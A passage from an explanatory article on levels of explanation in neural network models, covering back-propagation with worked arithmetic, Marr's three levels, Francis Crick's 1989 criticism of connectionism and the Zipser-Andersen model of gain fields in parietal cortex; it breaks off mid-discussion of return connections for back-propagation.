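# Levels of explanation for neural networks: Crick's criticism of connectionism and what simplified models can explain

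## Neural networks, levels of description and explanation

A neural network is a collection of simple computing elements that loosely resemble nerve cells and pass numbers to one another along connections of adjustable strength. In the 1980s a group of psychologists and computer scientists began to use small neural networks as models of human abilities such as reading aloud, recognising words and forming the past tense of verbs. This approach is called connectionism, and connectionist models usually acquire their connection strengths by learning. The models left out most of what biologists knew about nerve cells. Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who had turned to neuroscience, complained in 1989 that this made most of them a poor guide to the brain. Defenders answered that a model can explain behaviour because it leaves detail out.

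The dispute concerns levels of explanation, or how finely one has to describe a system to explain what it does. It began over small neural networks and continues with large language models. Researchers can read every number inside these models, but they still have to find out which description of those numbers explains what the models do.

### Units, weights and learning

A network consists of units joined by connections. Each unit has a number called its activation, and each connection has a number called its weight. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) describes the influence of one unit on another as the first unit's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. A positive weight excites the receiving unit and a negative weight inhibits it. The receiving unit adds these influences to a constant of its own, called the bias, and applies a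 function that keeps the result within bounds. A common choice, according to McClelland (1988) in *Connectionist Models and Psychological Evidence*, is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

Take a unit with two inputs. One sends 1.0 over a weight of 0.6, the other sends 0.5 over a weight of −0.8, and the bias is 0.2. The total input is

(1.0 × 0.6) + (0.5 × −0.8) + 0.2 = 0.4

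and the logistic function turns 0.4 into an activation of about 0.60. A network does nothing but this, many times over.

Some units receive input from outside and others deliver the output. Between them there may be one or more layers of hidden units, which do neither. Many tasks are impossible without hidden units, but for a long time they made learning difficult, because the task specifies the right values for the output units but not for the hidden units. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described a way around this problem. Back-propagation computes how much each weight contributed to the error, so that each weight can be changed in the direction that reduces the error.

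Suppose the unit above is an output unit and the right answer was 1. The usual measure of error is half the squared difference, here ½ × (0.60 − 1)², or 0.08. The rate at which this error changes with a weight is the product of three other rates. The error changes with the unit's activation at a rate of 0.60 − 1 = −0.40. The activation changes with the total input at a rate of 0.60 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.24, the slope of the logistic curve at that point. The total input changes with a weight at a rate equal to the activation coming in over it, which is 1.0 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second. The products are −0.096 and −0.048. Both are negative, so raising either weight would lower the error. With a step size of 1 (large for real training, but convenient on paper), the weights move to 0.696 and −0.752, the bias moves to 0.296, and the same inputs now produce 0.65 instead of 0.60.

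Suppose the input of 0.5 comes from a hidden unit. Nobody has specified a correct value for that unit, but the same arithmetic can be used to find how its activation affects the error. The error changes with the output unit's total input at a rate of −0.40 × 0.24 = −0.096. The hidden unit contributes to that total through a weight of −0.8, so the error changes with the hidden unit's activation at a rate of −0.096 × −0.8 = 0.077, which means that more activation would increase the error. If a hidden unit feeds several others, the procedure adds up one such term for each. One can then use the result to calculate corrections for the weights that lead into the hidden unit, and then for the layer before it.

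In one test of the procedure, Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a row of six on-or-off inputs is symmetrical about its middle. No single input carries any evidence about symmetry, so direct connections from input to output cannot solve the task. A network with two hidden units learned a solution after 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns. In each hidden unit, the weights from mirror-image positions are equal in size and opposite in sign, so a symmetrical pattern cancels to zero. The hidden units then stay off, and the output unit, which has a positive bias, comes on. The three sizes of weight are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, so no asymmetrical pattern can cancel to zero. The two hidden units have the same weights with the signs reversed, so any asymmetrical pattern switches on one of them, which shuts the output off.

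There are two ways to describe this small network. A low-level account describes it in terms of the smallest parts under consideration, in this case its seventeen numbers (fourteen weights and three biases). A high-level account says that the network weighs one half of the row against the other and that its output comes on when they balance, a property that many different sets of numbers could share.

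### What connectionists claimed about the mind

McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton opened *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, a chapter in the two volumes that launched connectionism in 1986, by asking what makes people smarter than machines. People are slower and less precise than computers, but far better at recognising objects in a scene or following a conversation. The prevailing view in cognitive science, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* calls classical, likened the mind to a digital computer running a program on strings of symbols. Connectionists held that a person's knowledge is stored in the strengths of connections between units rather than in a list of rules, and that many units use it at once.

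The connectionists' best-known example was a network that David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained to produce the past tense of English verbs. Children between about three and five often say "goed" or "taked", and psychologists had taken these errors as a sign that the child had discovered the rule "add -ed" and was applying it too widely. The network had no rule and no special units for exceptions, yet it learned the past tenses of 460 verbs in about 200 rounds of training, producing forms like "broked" along the way. So a system can make errors that look like the misuse of a rule without having that rule.

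One weakness in the design is that the network's childlike errors appeared when its training verbs changed from a set with many irregular verbs to a mostly regular one. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince also showed that the network did badly on some new regular verbs. McClelland conceded that the model was not a correct account of how people form the past tense, but defended it as a stepping stone that had introduced a new kind of explanation.

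Connectionists also pointed to what hidden units learned to represent. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on facts about two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian. Each fact was a triple, such as a person, the relation "has aunt" and the aunt. After training on 100 of the 104 triples, the network completed the other four correctly. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input did not indicate anyone's generation. Yet one hidden unit came to encode a person's generation, and others encoded nationality and branch of the family. This was evidence that a general learning procedure can find useful categories that no programmer supplied, though not that brains use the same procedure. Rumelhart and colleagues wrote in the same paper that back-propagation in its current form "is not a plausible model of learning in brains".

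### Marr's three levels

If these networks did not explain how neurons learn, it was fair to ask what they did explain. Most people who tried to answer used terms from David Marr, a vision scientist at MIT. In his book *Vision* (1982), Marr argued that understanding an information-processing system requires understanding it at three levels, which he introduced using the example of a supermarket cash register.

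The top level, which Marr called the computational theory, describes what a device computes and why it computes that rather than something else. A cash register, for example, adds prices rather than multiplying them because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order in which goods reach the cashier should not change the total, and neither should splitting them into two piles and paying for each. Returning an item should cancel its price. Together these conditions define addition, so we can explain why the machine adds without knowing how it works inside.

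The middle level is representation and algorithm. The register needs a way to represent numbers (thirty-seven can be 37, 100101 in binary, or XXXVII) and a procedure that works on numbers in that form. With Arabic numerals, the procedure can be the one taught in school, which is to add the rightmost digits first and carry. Roman numerals would require a different, clumsier procedure. The bottom level is the hardware, which might be notched wheels or electronic circuits. A child who adds and carries on paper may be following the same algorithm as the register, though the physical materials are different.

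Marr thought that the three levels constrain each other only loosely, and that each fact about a system needs an explanation at the right level. The afterimage people see after looking at a light bulb is explained mainly by the physical machinery of the eye. But an explanation of the Necker cube, a line drawing that flips between two orientations as one watches, would satisfy few people if it left out the two possible cubes, however much detail it included about neurons. Marr compared trying to understand perception from neurons alone to studying bird flight from feathers alone, without aerodynamics. The number three is less settled than the many later citations suggest. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, had counted four levels, with a separate one for committing an algorithm to particular mechanisms.

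The British psychologist Donald Broadbent placed connectionist models at the hardware level of this scheme and concluded that psychological evidence had no bearing on them. In *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent*, Rumelhart and McClelland (1985) replied that the models belonged at the middle level, that of the algorithm. Psychologists measure how long a task takes, which problems are hard and how performance declines under noise, and all of these depend on the algorithm. For example, two sorting programs can return the same sorted list, but their running times can grow at very different rates as the list gets longer.

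Rumelhart and McClelland also resisted a popular comparison between an ordinary psychological theory and a program in a high-level language, with a network as the machine-level code that a compiler makes from it. Program and code match exactly only because the compiler made one from the other, and the brain was not made that way. They preferred the relation between Newton's mechanics and quantum theory, where the coarser theory is simpler to use and mostly right, but wrong in places that can be identified only with the finer theory. This is a sound objection to assuming that an exact high-level description must exist. Whether one does exist has to be determined for each system.

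Chirimuuta (2022), in *Artifacts and levels of abstraction*, raises a more general worry about Marr's scheme. Marr explained his levels using only machines before he turned to brains, and the levels closely match an engineer's stages of deciding what a device should do, working out a procedure, and building it. Engineers separate these stages so that whoever works on one part can treat the rest as black boxes, but evolution need not have produced such a separation. Marr's three questions still stand, but we can only assume that their answers are cleanly separable for a brain, as they are guaranteed to be for a cash register.

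### Levels of size

McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, distinguishes Marr's levels from a hierarchy of sizes that runs from molecules through cells and circuits to the whole brain. Readers often confuse the two. The hierarchy of sizes comes from dividing a system into parts, so each level holds the components of the level above, and how many levels a system has is an empirical matter. Marr's levels are questions about what something computes, by what procedure, and in what material. These questions apply at every level of the hierarchy, so one can ask them about a whole circuit and again about a single neuron inside it.

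McClamrock's examples show that the kind of description can change while the size of the thing described stays the same. The same air valve in a carburettor is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them. We can describe the valve by its role in the engine, as a choke, or by what it is in itself, as a hinged metal plate, and both descriptions are of the same object.

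The confusion matters for connectionist models because their diagrams look like drawings of cells, so readers naturally take each unit for a neuron. Smolensky advised against this reading. He compared the networks with the cerebral cortex feature by feature and found that they agreed on very general points, such as storing knowledge in adjustable strengths of interaction, but disagreed on many others. For example, the models leave out the spatial positions of neurons, which affect how their signals combine. He placed the models between the neural level and the level of conscious concepts. He hoped that the best of them would eventually prove to be good approximations to what neurons do, but acknowledged in 1988 that this was still only a hope.

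### Prediction, simplification and mechanism

The target of an explanation is the fact or behaviour it is meant to explain. The same network can explain some targets well and others poorly. The past-tense network is a serious candidate for explaining why children say "goed", but a very poor one for explaining how cells in the cortex store verbs. McClelland was explicit that most connectionist models in psychology are meant to explain behaviour, for which the tests are behavioural experiments rather than recordings from neurons.

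A model can predict a target without explaining it. With a long enough table of past sales, a shopkeeper could predict what the register will print without knowing why. An explanation identifies what the target depends on, so it also covers what would happen if something were different. In the symmetry network, the mirrored weights explain the behaviour because changing one of them would stop some symmetrical patterns from cancelling. Predictive success also doesn't settle which of two explanations is right. Rumelhart and McClelland pointed out that models with quite different assumptions about memory can fit the same data.

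Models simplify in two ways that are easily confused. Abstraction leaves out details without saying anything false, as when we say that a cash register adds without saying what its wheels are made of. Idealization deliberately describes a system inaccurately. McClelland borrowed an example from Terrence Sejnowski, in which physicists model a magnet as a flat grid of point particles that each affect only their nearest neighbours, although real iron is neither flat nor made of points. The model succeeds if it shows the same large-scale behaviour as real iron, such as the abrupt changes of state that physicists call phase transitions, though it would be a bad way to calculate the pull of a particular bar.

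How much idealization is acceptable depends on the model's purpose. McClamrock requires only that the idealized behaviour be close enough to the real behaviour over a normal range of conditions. For most purposes, a device counts as an adder if it goes wrong only on astronomically large sums, but not if it goes wrong on any sum above 7. He doubts that there is a general rule for how close is close enough.

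It is often unclear which kind of simplification a connectionist model makes. A unit passes a smoothly varying number to its neighbours, while neurons signal over a distance in separate pulses. The model therefore misdescribes the cell if a unit stands for one cell at one moment, but it may be accurate and only leave out details of individual cells if a unit stands for the average firing rate of a large group. Smolensky listed firing rates, group averages and the voltage of a single cell among the possible interpretations, and said that it was not clear how to choose.

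A mechanistic explanation describes a system's parts, what they do, and how their organisation produces the phenomenon being explained. Such an explanation need not be low-level. McClamrock gives the example of an amplifier. One can explain how transistors, resistors, capacitors and a power source combine to amplify a signal without mentioning the materials they are made of. This account is mechanistic because it describes parts and their arrangement, and high-level because it holds for amplifiers made of many different materials. The account of the symmetry network as two hidden units that each compare one half of the row with the other is also both mechanistic and high-level.

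When different low-level arrangements produce the same high-level property, philosophers speak of multiple realization. The child and the cash register both realize the carrying algorithm. A symmetry network with weights in the ratio 1 : 3 : 9 would detect symmetry just as one with 1 : 2 : 4 does, by balancing the two halves of the input against each other. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used cases like these to argue that low-level detail can be irrelevant to an explanation and can even make it worse. A supporter of Crick can reply that the brain is one particular arrangement, and that a model which would fit many possible brains may miss how ours works.

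The sides disagree on two questions. The first is whether a simplified model can explain its target at all if it omits or misdescribes parts of the system. The second is whether a simplified model can explain the target better than a detailed account when both are available.

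## Crick's criticism of connectionist models

Crick published his criticism when connectionism was growing quickly. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) cites an estimate by Michel Rappa and Koenraad Debackere of MIT that the number of neural network researchers rose from 200 in 1986 to 1,200 in 1988. A 1985 meeting in Santa Barbara had 60 participants, and a 1987 conference in San Diego had 1,500. In 1988 a manager at DARPA, which funds research for the US Department of Defense, reportedly called the technology "more important than the atom bomb".

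In *The recent excitement about neural networks*, a short essay for *Nature*, Crick (1989) acknowledged that the new algorithms had remarkable properties and had seemed to promise a fresh approach to how the brain computes. But he wrote that most of the networks were "unrealistic in important respects".

Crick had contributed to the field himself. He and Asanuma wrote a chapter on the anatomy of the cerebral cortex for the connectionists' 1986 volumes, and Olazaran lists him among the Nobel laureates who had worked on neural networks. In 1989 he drafted a paper called *Neuroscience for Modellers*.

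Crick made three separate criticisms of connectionist models in his essay, talks, interviews and later writing. He argued that the models are false as descriptions of the brain, that getting a network to perform a task does not produce a theory of how the brain performs it, and that modellers should look inside the brain instead of guessing from outside how it works.

### What real neurons do differently

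A neuron receives signals mostly on short branches called dendrites and sends its own, as electrical pulses, down a long fibre called the axon. The axon meets another cell at a synapse, where it usually releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter that acts on the other cell's receptors. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) points out that this chemistry makes the synapse one-way.

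Crick's best-known objection is about back-propagation. According to *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), he pointed out that it seems to require information to travel backwards along the axon, which does not fit realistic models of neurons. In the worked example of a hidden unit, the correction came from multiplying −0.096, a quantity that belongs to the output unit, by −0.8, the weight between the two units. A computer program can look up both numbers. If the units were neurons, the output cell would have to send its number back to the hidden cell, but the only connection between them is the hidden cell's axon, which carries signals in the opposite direction.

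A second connection from the output cell back to the hidden cell would let the error signal travel backward, but its strength would have to match that of the forward connection. It would also need a strength of −0.8, and when training moved the forward weight to −0.752, the return weight would have to change to the same value, even though the two synapses are on different cells. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) lists this symmetry among the reasons researchers have long thought back-propagation implausible for the cortex, along with the need for long-range communication and global coordination. Timing is another difficulty, because a program finishes its forward calculation before it runs the backward one. *Brain-inspired Computational Intelligence via Predictive Coding* (2023) identifies this pair of passes as historically the major criticism.

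Most connectionist models also differ from the brain in that a unit can excite one neighbour and inhibit another. According to *Advancing the Biological Plausibility and Efficacy of Hebbian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), this violates a biological constraint, since a real neuron does not mix positive and negative weights in this way. All six input units in the symmetry network described earlier break the constraint, because each excites one hidden unit and inhibits the other.

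The predictive-coding survey traces discussion of back-propagation's implausibility to Crick's 1989 essay. That gives him slightly too much credit, since Rumelhart and colleagues had conceded in 1986 that back-propagation was not a plausible model of learning in brains. Crick differed from them over how much this mattered.

Crick also saw problems with the obvious alternative, the best-known biological learning rule. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed this rule in 1949, and it strengthens a connection when the cells at both ends are active together. A synapse could follow it using only information available at the synapse. But *Biased Random-Walk Learning* notes that most of the impressive results with networks came from more sophisticated procedures, and it quotes Crick asking whether it is a law that such algorithms must be "either representationally impoverished or mechanistically overcomplex".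 That is, a learning rule may have to be either too simple to learn enough or dependent on machinery that no brain has. Crick put this as a question, and researchers have since proposed several ways for a network to avoid sending errors back along the axon.

It is also risky to treat any list of biological facts as final. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* warns that claims about biological plausibility usually rest on simplified pictures of the brain that are wrong in many details. That synapses transmit in only one direction is about as well established as such facts get, but the inference that the brain therefore cannot do anything like back-propagation is much less secure.

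### A network that works and a theory of the brain

Much of the excitement came from demonstrations such as NETtalk, which Crick cited. Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg had taught a network to read English aloud. It took in seven letters at a time and produced the sound of the middle one, using 203 input units, 80 hidden units and 26 output units. After training on a 1,024-word text, it was 95% accurate on that text and 78% accurate on a further passage from the same speaker. DECtalk, a commercial product that used hand-written rules, did better but had taken years to develop. NETtalk had taken a single summer, and Olazaran reports that researchers saw this difference as a sign of what networks could do.

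NETtalk's success shows that English spelling contains regularities that a network of its size can find, but not that people find the same regularities or use them in the same way. Crick also cited a similar network, which Ning Qian and Sejnowski trained by the same procedure to predict the local structure of proteins from their chemical sequence. Its predictions were useful, but nobody took it for a theory of how proteins fold. If success at a task were evidence that a network works like the thing it imitates, the protein network's success would be evidence that proteins fold the way the network computes.

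In 1993, in Web of Stories' *Interest in the brain generates many questionable theories*, Crick gave what he admitted was a caricature of the attitude he objected to. A physicist learns something superficial about the brain, decides his expertise will be useful, and produces a theory without much caring how anyone would test it on a brain. "They just like the idea because it's such a pretty idea," Crick said. He added that much the same had happened with people in artificial intelligence. According to the National Library of Medicine's *From Molecular Biology to Neurobiology, 1976-2004*, Crick similarly thought that modellers seemed no more interested than psychologists in how closely their models approximated nature.

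Crick was milder about connectionism itself in the interview than in the essay. He doubted that brains work like ordinary computers and thought parallel distributed processing "more brain-like". He expected ideas based on it to become more and more useful, but added that nobody could be sure in advance.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose 1969 book had helped end an earlier wave of research on neural networks, made a related complaint from computer science. Rumelhart and colleagues had trained a small network to tell whether the number of active inputs, out of four, was odd or even. It needed 2,825 presentations of each of the 16 possible patterns, or 45,200 in all. Minsky and Papert argued that no one could tell whether this was a good or bad result without knowing why the procedure needed so many trials. They had noticed the same gap between getting a network to work and understanding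 why it works, though they were not concerned with neurons.

### Mendel, protein folding and the right level

In a talk at Stanford nine years before the essay, Crick (1980) compared neurobiology with molecular biology. The talk contains some of the best material for defending connectionism. He said that even molecular biologists do not always need to work at the molecular level, and gave Mendelian genetics as his example. Mendel explained why a trait that disappears in one generation of pea plants returns in about a quarter of the next. He supposed that each plant carries two factors for the trait and passes on one of them. Crick called this "a high level discovery". It required no knowledge of molecules, or even of what cells look like under a microscope, and one could study inheritance by breeding flies and looking at their eyes.

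He concluded that scientists have to ask at what level they can hope to find some simplicity. He added that it was partly luck that Mendelian genetics was so simple in outline, and that even there researchers eventually had to look inside the organism, because the patterns became too complex for breeding experiments to prove anything.

His other example was protein folding. A gene specifies a chain of amino acids, which folds into the shape the protein needs to function. Predicting that shape was extremely difficult, because every part of the chain interacts with many others and the shape depends on a fine balance of attraction and repulsion. The early molecular biologists ignored the problem, assumed that the chains fold somehow, and worked on how genes specify the sequence. Crick said that this "turned out to be the very wise thing to do", although it left the folding problem unsolved.

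A connectionist could defend back-propagation in the same way. Brains evidently have some means of adjusting their synapses so that people learn to read, and a modeller can use back-propagation as a stand-in for it while studying what a trained network can do. The comparison holds up to a point, but molecular biologists assumed only that proteins fold, which is true, and did not need a false account of how they fold. Back-propagation is a specific procedure, and a network trained with another one might arrive at different weights. The stand-in is harmless if the result that interests the modeller would be much the same under any reasonable learning procedure. The modeller can check this by training the network in other ways.

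Crick doubted that neurobiologists could easily copy the strategy. Molecular biology had advanced quickly partly because a purified enzyme works in a test tube more or less as it does in a cell. A neuron removed from the visual cortex would not behave as it did in place. He said that memory and perception resemble the folding problem because very many elements interact in subtle ways and we cannot easily separate them.

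This observation is a reason to distrust a model whose units are cruder than neurons, because small differences between elements might matter once thousands of them interact. But it also means that facts about single neurons will not explain perception unless someone works out what the neurons do together, and a network model is one of the few tools for doing that.

### Neurons first, or several levels at once

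By the 1990s Crick held more firmly that the study of neurons should come first. Information Philosopher's *Francis Crick* reproduces long passages from *The Astonishing Hypothesis* (1994), in which he replied to philosophers and psychologists who thought it too early to study neurons. He argued that it was premature to describe how the brain works by treating it as a black box, especially in everyday language or the language of programmable computers. "To understand the brain you must understand neurons", he wrote, and above all how vast numbers of them act together. In *Thinking about the Brain*, which the website Brewminate quotes, he had similarly complained that psychologists study the inputs and outputs and try to deduce what is inside the box.

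In the book, Crick allowed that rough high-level descriptions of how people perceive, think and act might become possible, but only after scientists had worked out what goes on in the brain. He expected these to be more correct and more compact than today's "fuzzy folk notions". He agreed with the connectionists that a good high-level description would be worth having, but disagreed about when anyone could expect to find one.

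Crick's own example from genetics does not support a fixed order of explanation, since Mendel's account came decades before the molecular one. Crick could answer that Mendel was lucky and that the brain is more complicated, and both may be true. But that makes "neurons first" a judgement about where research is likely to succeed rather than a general truth about explanation.

Sejnowski and the philosopher Patricia Churchland offered a different strategy. Their main statements of it appeared in 1988, before Crick's essay, which cited one of them. In *Computational Neuroscience*, Sejnowski, Koch and Churchland (1988) defined the aim of their field as explaining how the brain uses electrical and chemical signals to process information. They reported that simplified models of large networks were already giving new insights. They saw brain models as connecting the microscopic level, which biologists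 study with molecular and cellular techniques, to the level of whole systems, which biologists study through behaviour. On this view, the amount of cellular detail a model needs depends on which levels it is meant to connect. For example, a model of how a large population of cells could work out the shape of an object may not need the chemistry that a model of how one synapse changes does.

Sejnowski and Churchland agreed with Crick that psychologists could not ignore the brain. In a passage that Olazaran quotes, they noted that some researchers had taken Marr's levels to be independent and had concluded that neuroscience was irrelevant to cognition. *What Is Computational Neuroscience* (1988) argues instead that "the neuronal organization matters", and praises connectionist models as surprisingly powerful and more biologically plausible. Its examples include a network by Sidney Lehky and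 Sejnowski that computes an object's shape from the pattern of light and dark in an image.

That praise compares neural networks with conventional artificial intelligence, which modelled thought as the manipulation of symbols without regard to neurons. A network can be more like a brain than a symbolic program is and still differ from a brain in important ways, so Crick could have accepted the comparison without withdrawing his criticism. The remaining disagreement was about whether models this far from real neurons could already teach us something about the brain. Christof Koch, the second author of the 1988 paper, evidently thought the positions could be reconciled, since he worked with Crick on consciousness from 1990 until Crick's death in 2004.

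### Which charges count against explanation

The objection that connectionist models misdescribe the brain counts directly against claims that brains learn by back-propagation or that each unit is a neuron. It counts against an explanation of behaviour only if that behaviour depends on the model's unrealistic features.

In the symmetry network, an input cell can excite one hidden cell and inhibit the other, but correcting this probably would not change the high-level explanation of how the network works. If input cells could only excite, we could still build the network by adding relay cells. Each input cell would excite one hidden cell directly and also excite a relay that inhibits the other. The network would still detect symmetry by weighing one half of the row against the other, and changing one of the mirrored weights would still spoil the balance.

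An explanation of how the network came to have those weights is more vulnerable to Crick's criticism. Ordinary training can change a weight's sign, which is impossible for a connection that can only excite. Similarly, the family-tree network did discover the category of generation, regardless of how brains work. But if a psychologist used the network to explain how children acquire that category, the learning procedure would be part of the explanation, and Crick's objection would fully apply.

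The cognitive scientists Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn criticized connectionism from the opposite direction in 1988. They argued that only the algorithm and the representations it uses belong to psychology, and that how a system implements them is irrelevant. They believed that thinking requires structured symbols, since a person who can think that Mary loves Paul can also think that Paul loves Mary. In their view, connectionist networks were at best theories of how a physical system might process such symbols. If they were right that networks could only describe the implementation, and Crick was right that networks described it badly, then networks could explain little.

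Connectionists can answer Crick as Rumelhart and McClelland had answered Broadbent, by saying that the networks are hypotheses about the algorithm. But someone who sets aside the differences between units and neurons as irrelevant cannot also claim the similarities as evidence, which supporters of the networks did not always admit. According to *Connectionism Reconsidered*, models that use back-propagation lack the biological justification available to some other networks, so they have to be justified in another way. For a psychological model, the obvious evidence is behaviour, including the errors people make, the time they take and what happens when learning conditions change.

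The criticism that a working network is not a theory applies at every level of description. If nobody knows why a network that reads aloud succeeds or fails, it does not explain reading in either psychology or neuroscience. More biological detail would not fix this, since a very realistic simulation could also produce the right output for reasons that nobody understood. To turn the network into an explanation, researchers would have to identify what its success depends on, like the mirrored weights in the symmetry network, and provide evidence that people depend on the same thing.

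Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, and Crick's advice to look inside the brain addresses this weakness in behavioural evidence. It does not settle how far inside researchers have to look. They might record from groups of cells, trace their connections or identify the chemicals at a synapse. In the 1980 talk, Crick argued for going inside the organism because one eventually can't prove things from outside. By that standard, a modeller has to go only far enough to decide between rival accounts. Researchers could test one network in the essay's reference list, by David Zipser and Richard Andersen, in this way by comparing its hidden units with recordings from neurons in monkeys.

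## The parietal cortex network and the problem of back-propagation

Zipser and Andersen's network computes where an object is relative to the head. The position of the object's image on the retina is not enough to determine this, because the image moves whenever the eyes move. If a lamp is 10° to the right of the point of gaze, and the eyes point 20° to the left, the lamp is 10° to the left of straight ahead. People can reach accurately for an object wherever they are looking, so their brains must combine the two angles.

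In *The role of the posterior parietal cortex in coordinate transformations*, a companion to their paper in *Nature*, Andersen and Zipser (1988) looked for this combination in a region near the top and back of the brain. People and monkeys with damage there can see objects but cannot reach for them accurately.

### Neurons that combine light and eye position

Andersen's group recorded from single neurons in area 7a, a part of this region, in monkeys with their heads fixed. A monkey looked at nine points on a screen in turn, and each time a light flashed at the same place on its retina. One neuron fired strongly when the monkey looked 20° up or 20° left, less when it looked straight ahead, and not at all when it looked 20° down or 20° right. Eye movements also shift the background across the retina, so the researchers made many recordings in darkness. They also tested 12 neurons with prisms,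 which made the monkey turn its eyes while the background stayed in place on the retina, and the responses of 11 still depended on eye position.

Each neuron's receptive field (the area of the retina where light affects the neuron) stayed the same wherever the monkey looked. Eye position changed only the strength of the response. Andersen and Zipser described the firing rate as a product, A = G × W, where W depends on where the light falls on the retina and G, the gain, depends on eye position. They called the pattern of responses across the nine eye positions a gain field. Many gain fields were roughly planar, meaning the response rose steadily in one direction of gaze, like the height of a sloping roof.

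A single neuron like this cannot indicate a position in space. A moderate response could come from a light at the centre of the receptive field with the eyes in an unfavourable position, or from a light off to one side with the eyes in a favourable one. Several neurons with different receptive fields and slopes can resolve the ambiguity. Andersen and Zipser never found a neuron in area 7a that responded to one place relative to the head wherever the eyes pointed.

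### The network and its hidden units

The network had 104 inputs. A hundred of them formed a 10-by-10 grid that represented the retina, with centres 8° apart, and each responded most to light at its own position. The activity of the other four rose or fell steadily with the horizontal or vertical angle of the eyes. Andersen and Zipser modelled both kinds of input on neurons in area 7a that respond only to light or only to eye position. The inputs fed a layer of hidden units (nine in one simulation), and these fed two or four output units that represented the light's direction relative to the head.

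Training began with random weights. On each trial the network received a retinal position and an eye position, and back-propagation adjusted the weights to reduce the difference between the output and the correct answer. Within about 1,000 trials the error was smaller than the 8° spacing between neighbouring retinal inputs, and with more training it almost disappeared. A monkey would need its own source of correct answers, and Andersen and Zipser suggested eye position, because after an animal turns its eyes to a light, the angle of the eyes gives the light's direction relative to the head.

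The training did not reward the hidden units for resembling neurons, but afterward they had large receptive fields that stayed in place on the retina, and the strength of their responses varied with eye position in a roughly planar way. Zipser recalled in *Modeling cortical computation with backpropagation* that this result was unexpected, and that the hidden units could account in considerable detail for about half the neurons in the area.

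The units only add up their inputs, but the logistic function makes their responses look like products. Suppose a light adds 2 to a hidden unit's total input. If eye position contributes −4, the light raises the activation from 0.02 to 0.12. If eye position contributes −2, the same light raises it from 0.12 to 0.50, an increase almost four times as large. The activity without any light also rises, and 28% of the neurons with planar gain fields showed the same parallel change. Near the top of the logistic curve, the response to light shrinks as the background activity rises, because a unit already close to 1 has little room to respond. Some neurons behaved that way too.

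Part of the resemblance would have appeared without any learning. In the simplest version of the model, each eye-position input varies linearly with eye angle, so any weighted sum of these inputs is a plane. The logistic function can bend this plane but cannot give it a peak. For a light at a fixed place on the retina, a hidden unit's total activity must therefore slope in one direction, whatever its weights. Zipser (1989), in *The Back Propagation Technique For Modeling Cortical Computation*, reported that the total gain fields were planar for all the hidden units and for 80% of the neurons. The network did not reproduce the peaked gain fields that Andersen and Zipser had found in 22% of the neurons, and they suggested that those cells might not take part in this transformation.

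Training had a clearer effect on the receptive fields. In untrained units, the receptive fields were irregular, with several peaks, and training smoothed them and accentuated a single peak. The form of the output affected the gain fields. To isolate the response to the light, Zipser subtracted the activity recorded before the light came on. By this measure, 78% of the hidden units' gain fields were planar or steadily rising when the output represented direction as the eye position needed to look at the light. The figure was 36% when the output represented direction as the place where the light would fall on the retina if the eyes pointed straight ahead, and 55% for the neurons.

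### Training the network with a single reward

Zipser wrote that these results do not imply that the brain uses back-propagation, though they raise the possibility that it uses some analogous procedure. He and Andersen did not need a stronger claim to explain the peculiar responses of neurons in area 7a. They argued that a layered network produces such responses partway through converting retinal positions into head-centred ones. This explanation would fail if the responses were a by-product of back-propagation, so they proposed checking whether more brain-like models would also produce them.

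Mazzoni, Andersen and Jordan (1990), in *AR-P learning applied to a network model of cortical area 7a*, ran such a check. They kept the three layers but replaced the individual corrections with a single reward, r, which every unit received after each trial. The reward ranged from 0 for an answer more than 80° off to 1 for a perfect one. Each hidden or output unit now either fired or did not, with the probability of firing given by the logistic function. A part of the brain that monitored only where the animal looked or reached could calculate r without information about individual neurons in area 7a.

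The main part of the rule changes a weight by a constant times r × (x − p) × the input over that connection. Here x is 1 if the unit fired and 0 if it did not, and p is the probability that it would fire. (A second, much weaker term penalises failures.) Suppose a unit fires with probability 0.6, its input is 1 and the constant is 0.3. If the reward averages 0.9 when the unit fires, its weight rises on those trials by an average of 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.108. If the reward averages 0.7 when the unit is silent, the weight falls on those trials by an average of 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.126. The unit fires on 60% of trials, so the average change over all trials is

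(0.6 × 0.108) − (0.4 × 0.126) = 0.0144

and the weight drifts upwards, because firing earns more than silence. Back-propagation calculates each weight's influence on the error exactly, while this rule estimates it by trial and error. The rule uses only the unit's input, its own activity and the reward.

Learning was noisier than with back-propagation but took about as long. The hidden units again developed large receptive fields and mostly planar gain fields. The individual weights differed between the two methods, but for a given training pattern Mazzoni and colleagues could transfer the weights from one kind of network to the other with no appreciable loss of accuracy. Their 1991 journal article, *A more biologically plausible learning rule for neural networks*, concludes that a network "does not require back propagation to acquire biologically interesting properties".

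Gain fields can therefore develop without detailed error signals for each unit, but this doesn't show that every learning rule would produce them. Both rules improve the same kind of measure of how close the answer was, one by exact calculation and the other by noisy estimates. Mazzoni and colleagues also compared the hidden units with neurons only qualitatively, and their use of linear eye-position inputs accounts for some of the resemblance. In these simulations, the format of the inputs and outputs mattered more than whether each unit received its own error signal.

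### Why back-propagation seems to need copied weights

Large networks learn slowly from a single reward, because each unit's influence on it is hard to separate from the random effects of all the others. Learning would be much more efficient if a brain could send each unit its own correction. The main obstacle was the need for return connections that match the forward ones.

If two hidden units feed one output unit through weights of 2 and −1, and the output is 0.5 too low, the error is +0.5. Back-propagation multiplies this error by each weight, which gives corrections of 1 and −0.5. The first hidden unit should become more active, and the second, which inhibits the output, should become less active. To deliver exactly these corrections, the return connections would need strengths of 2 and −1.

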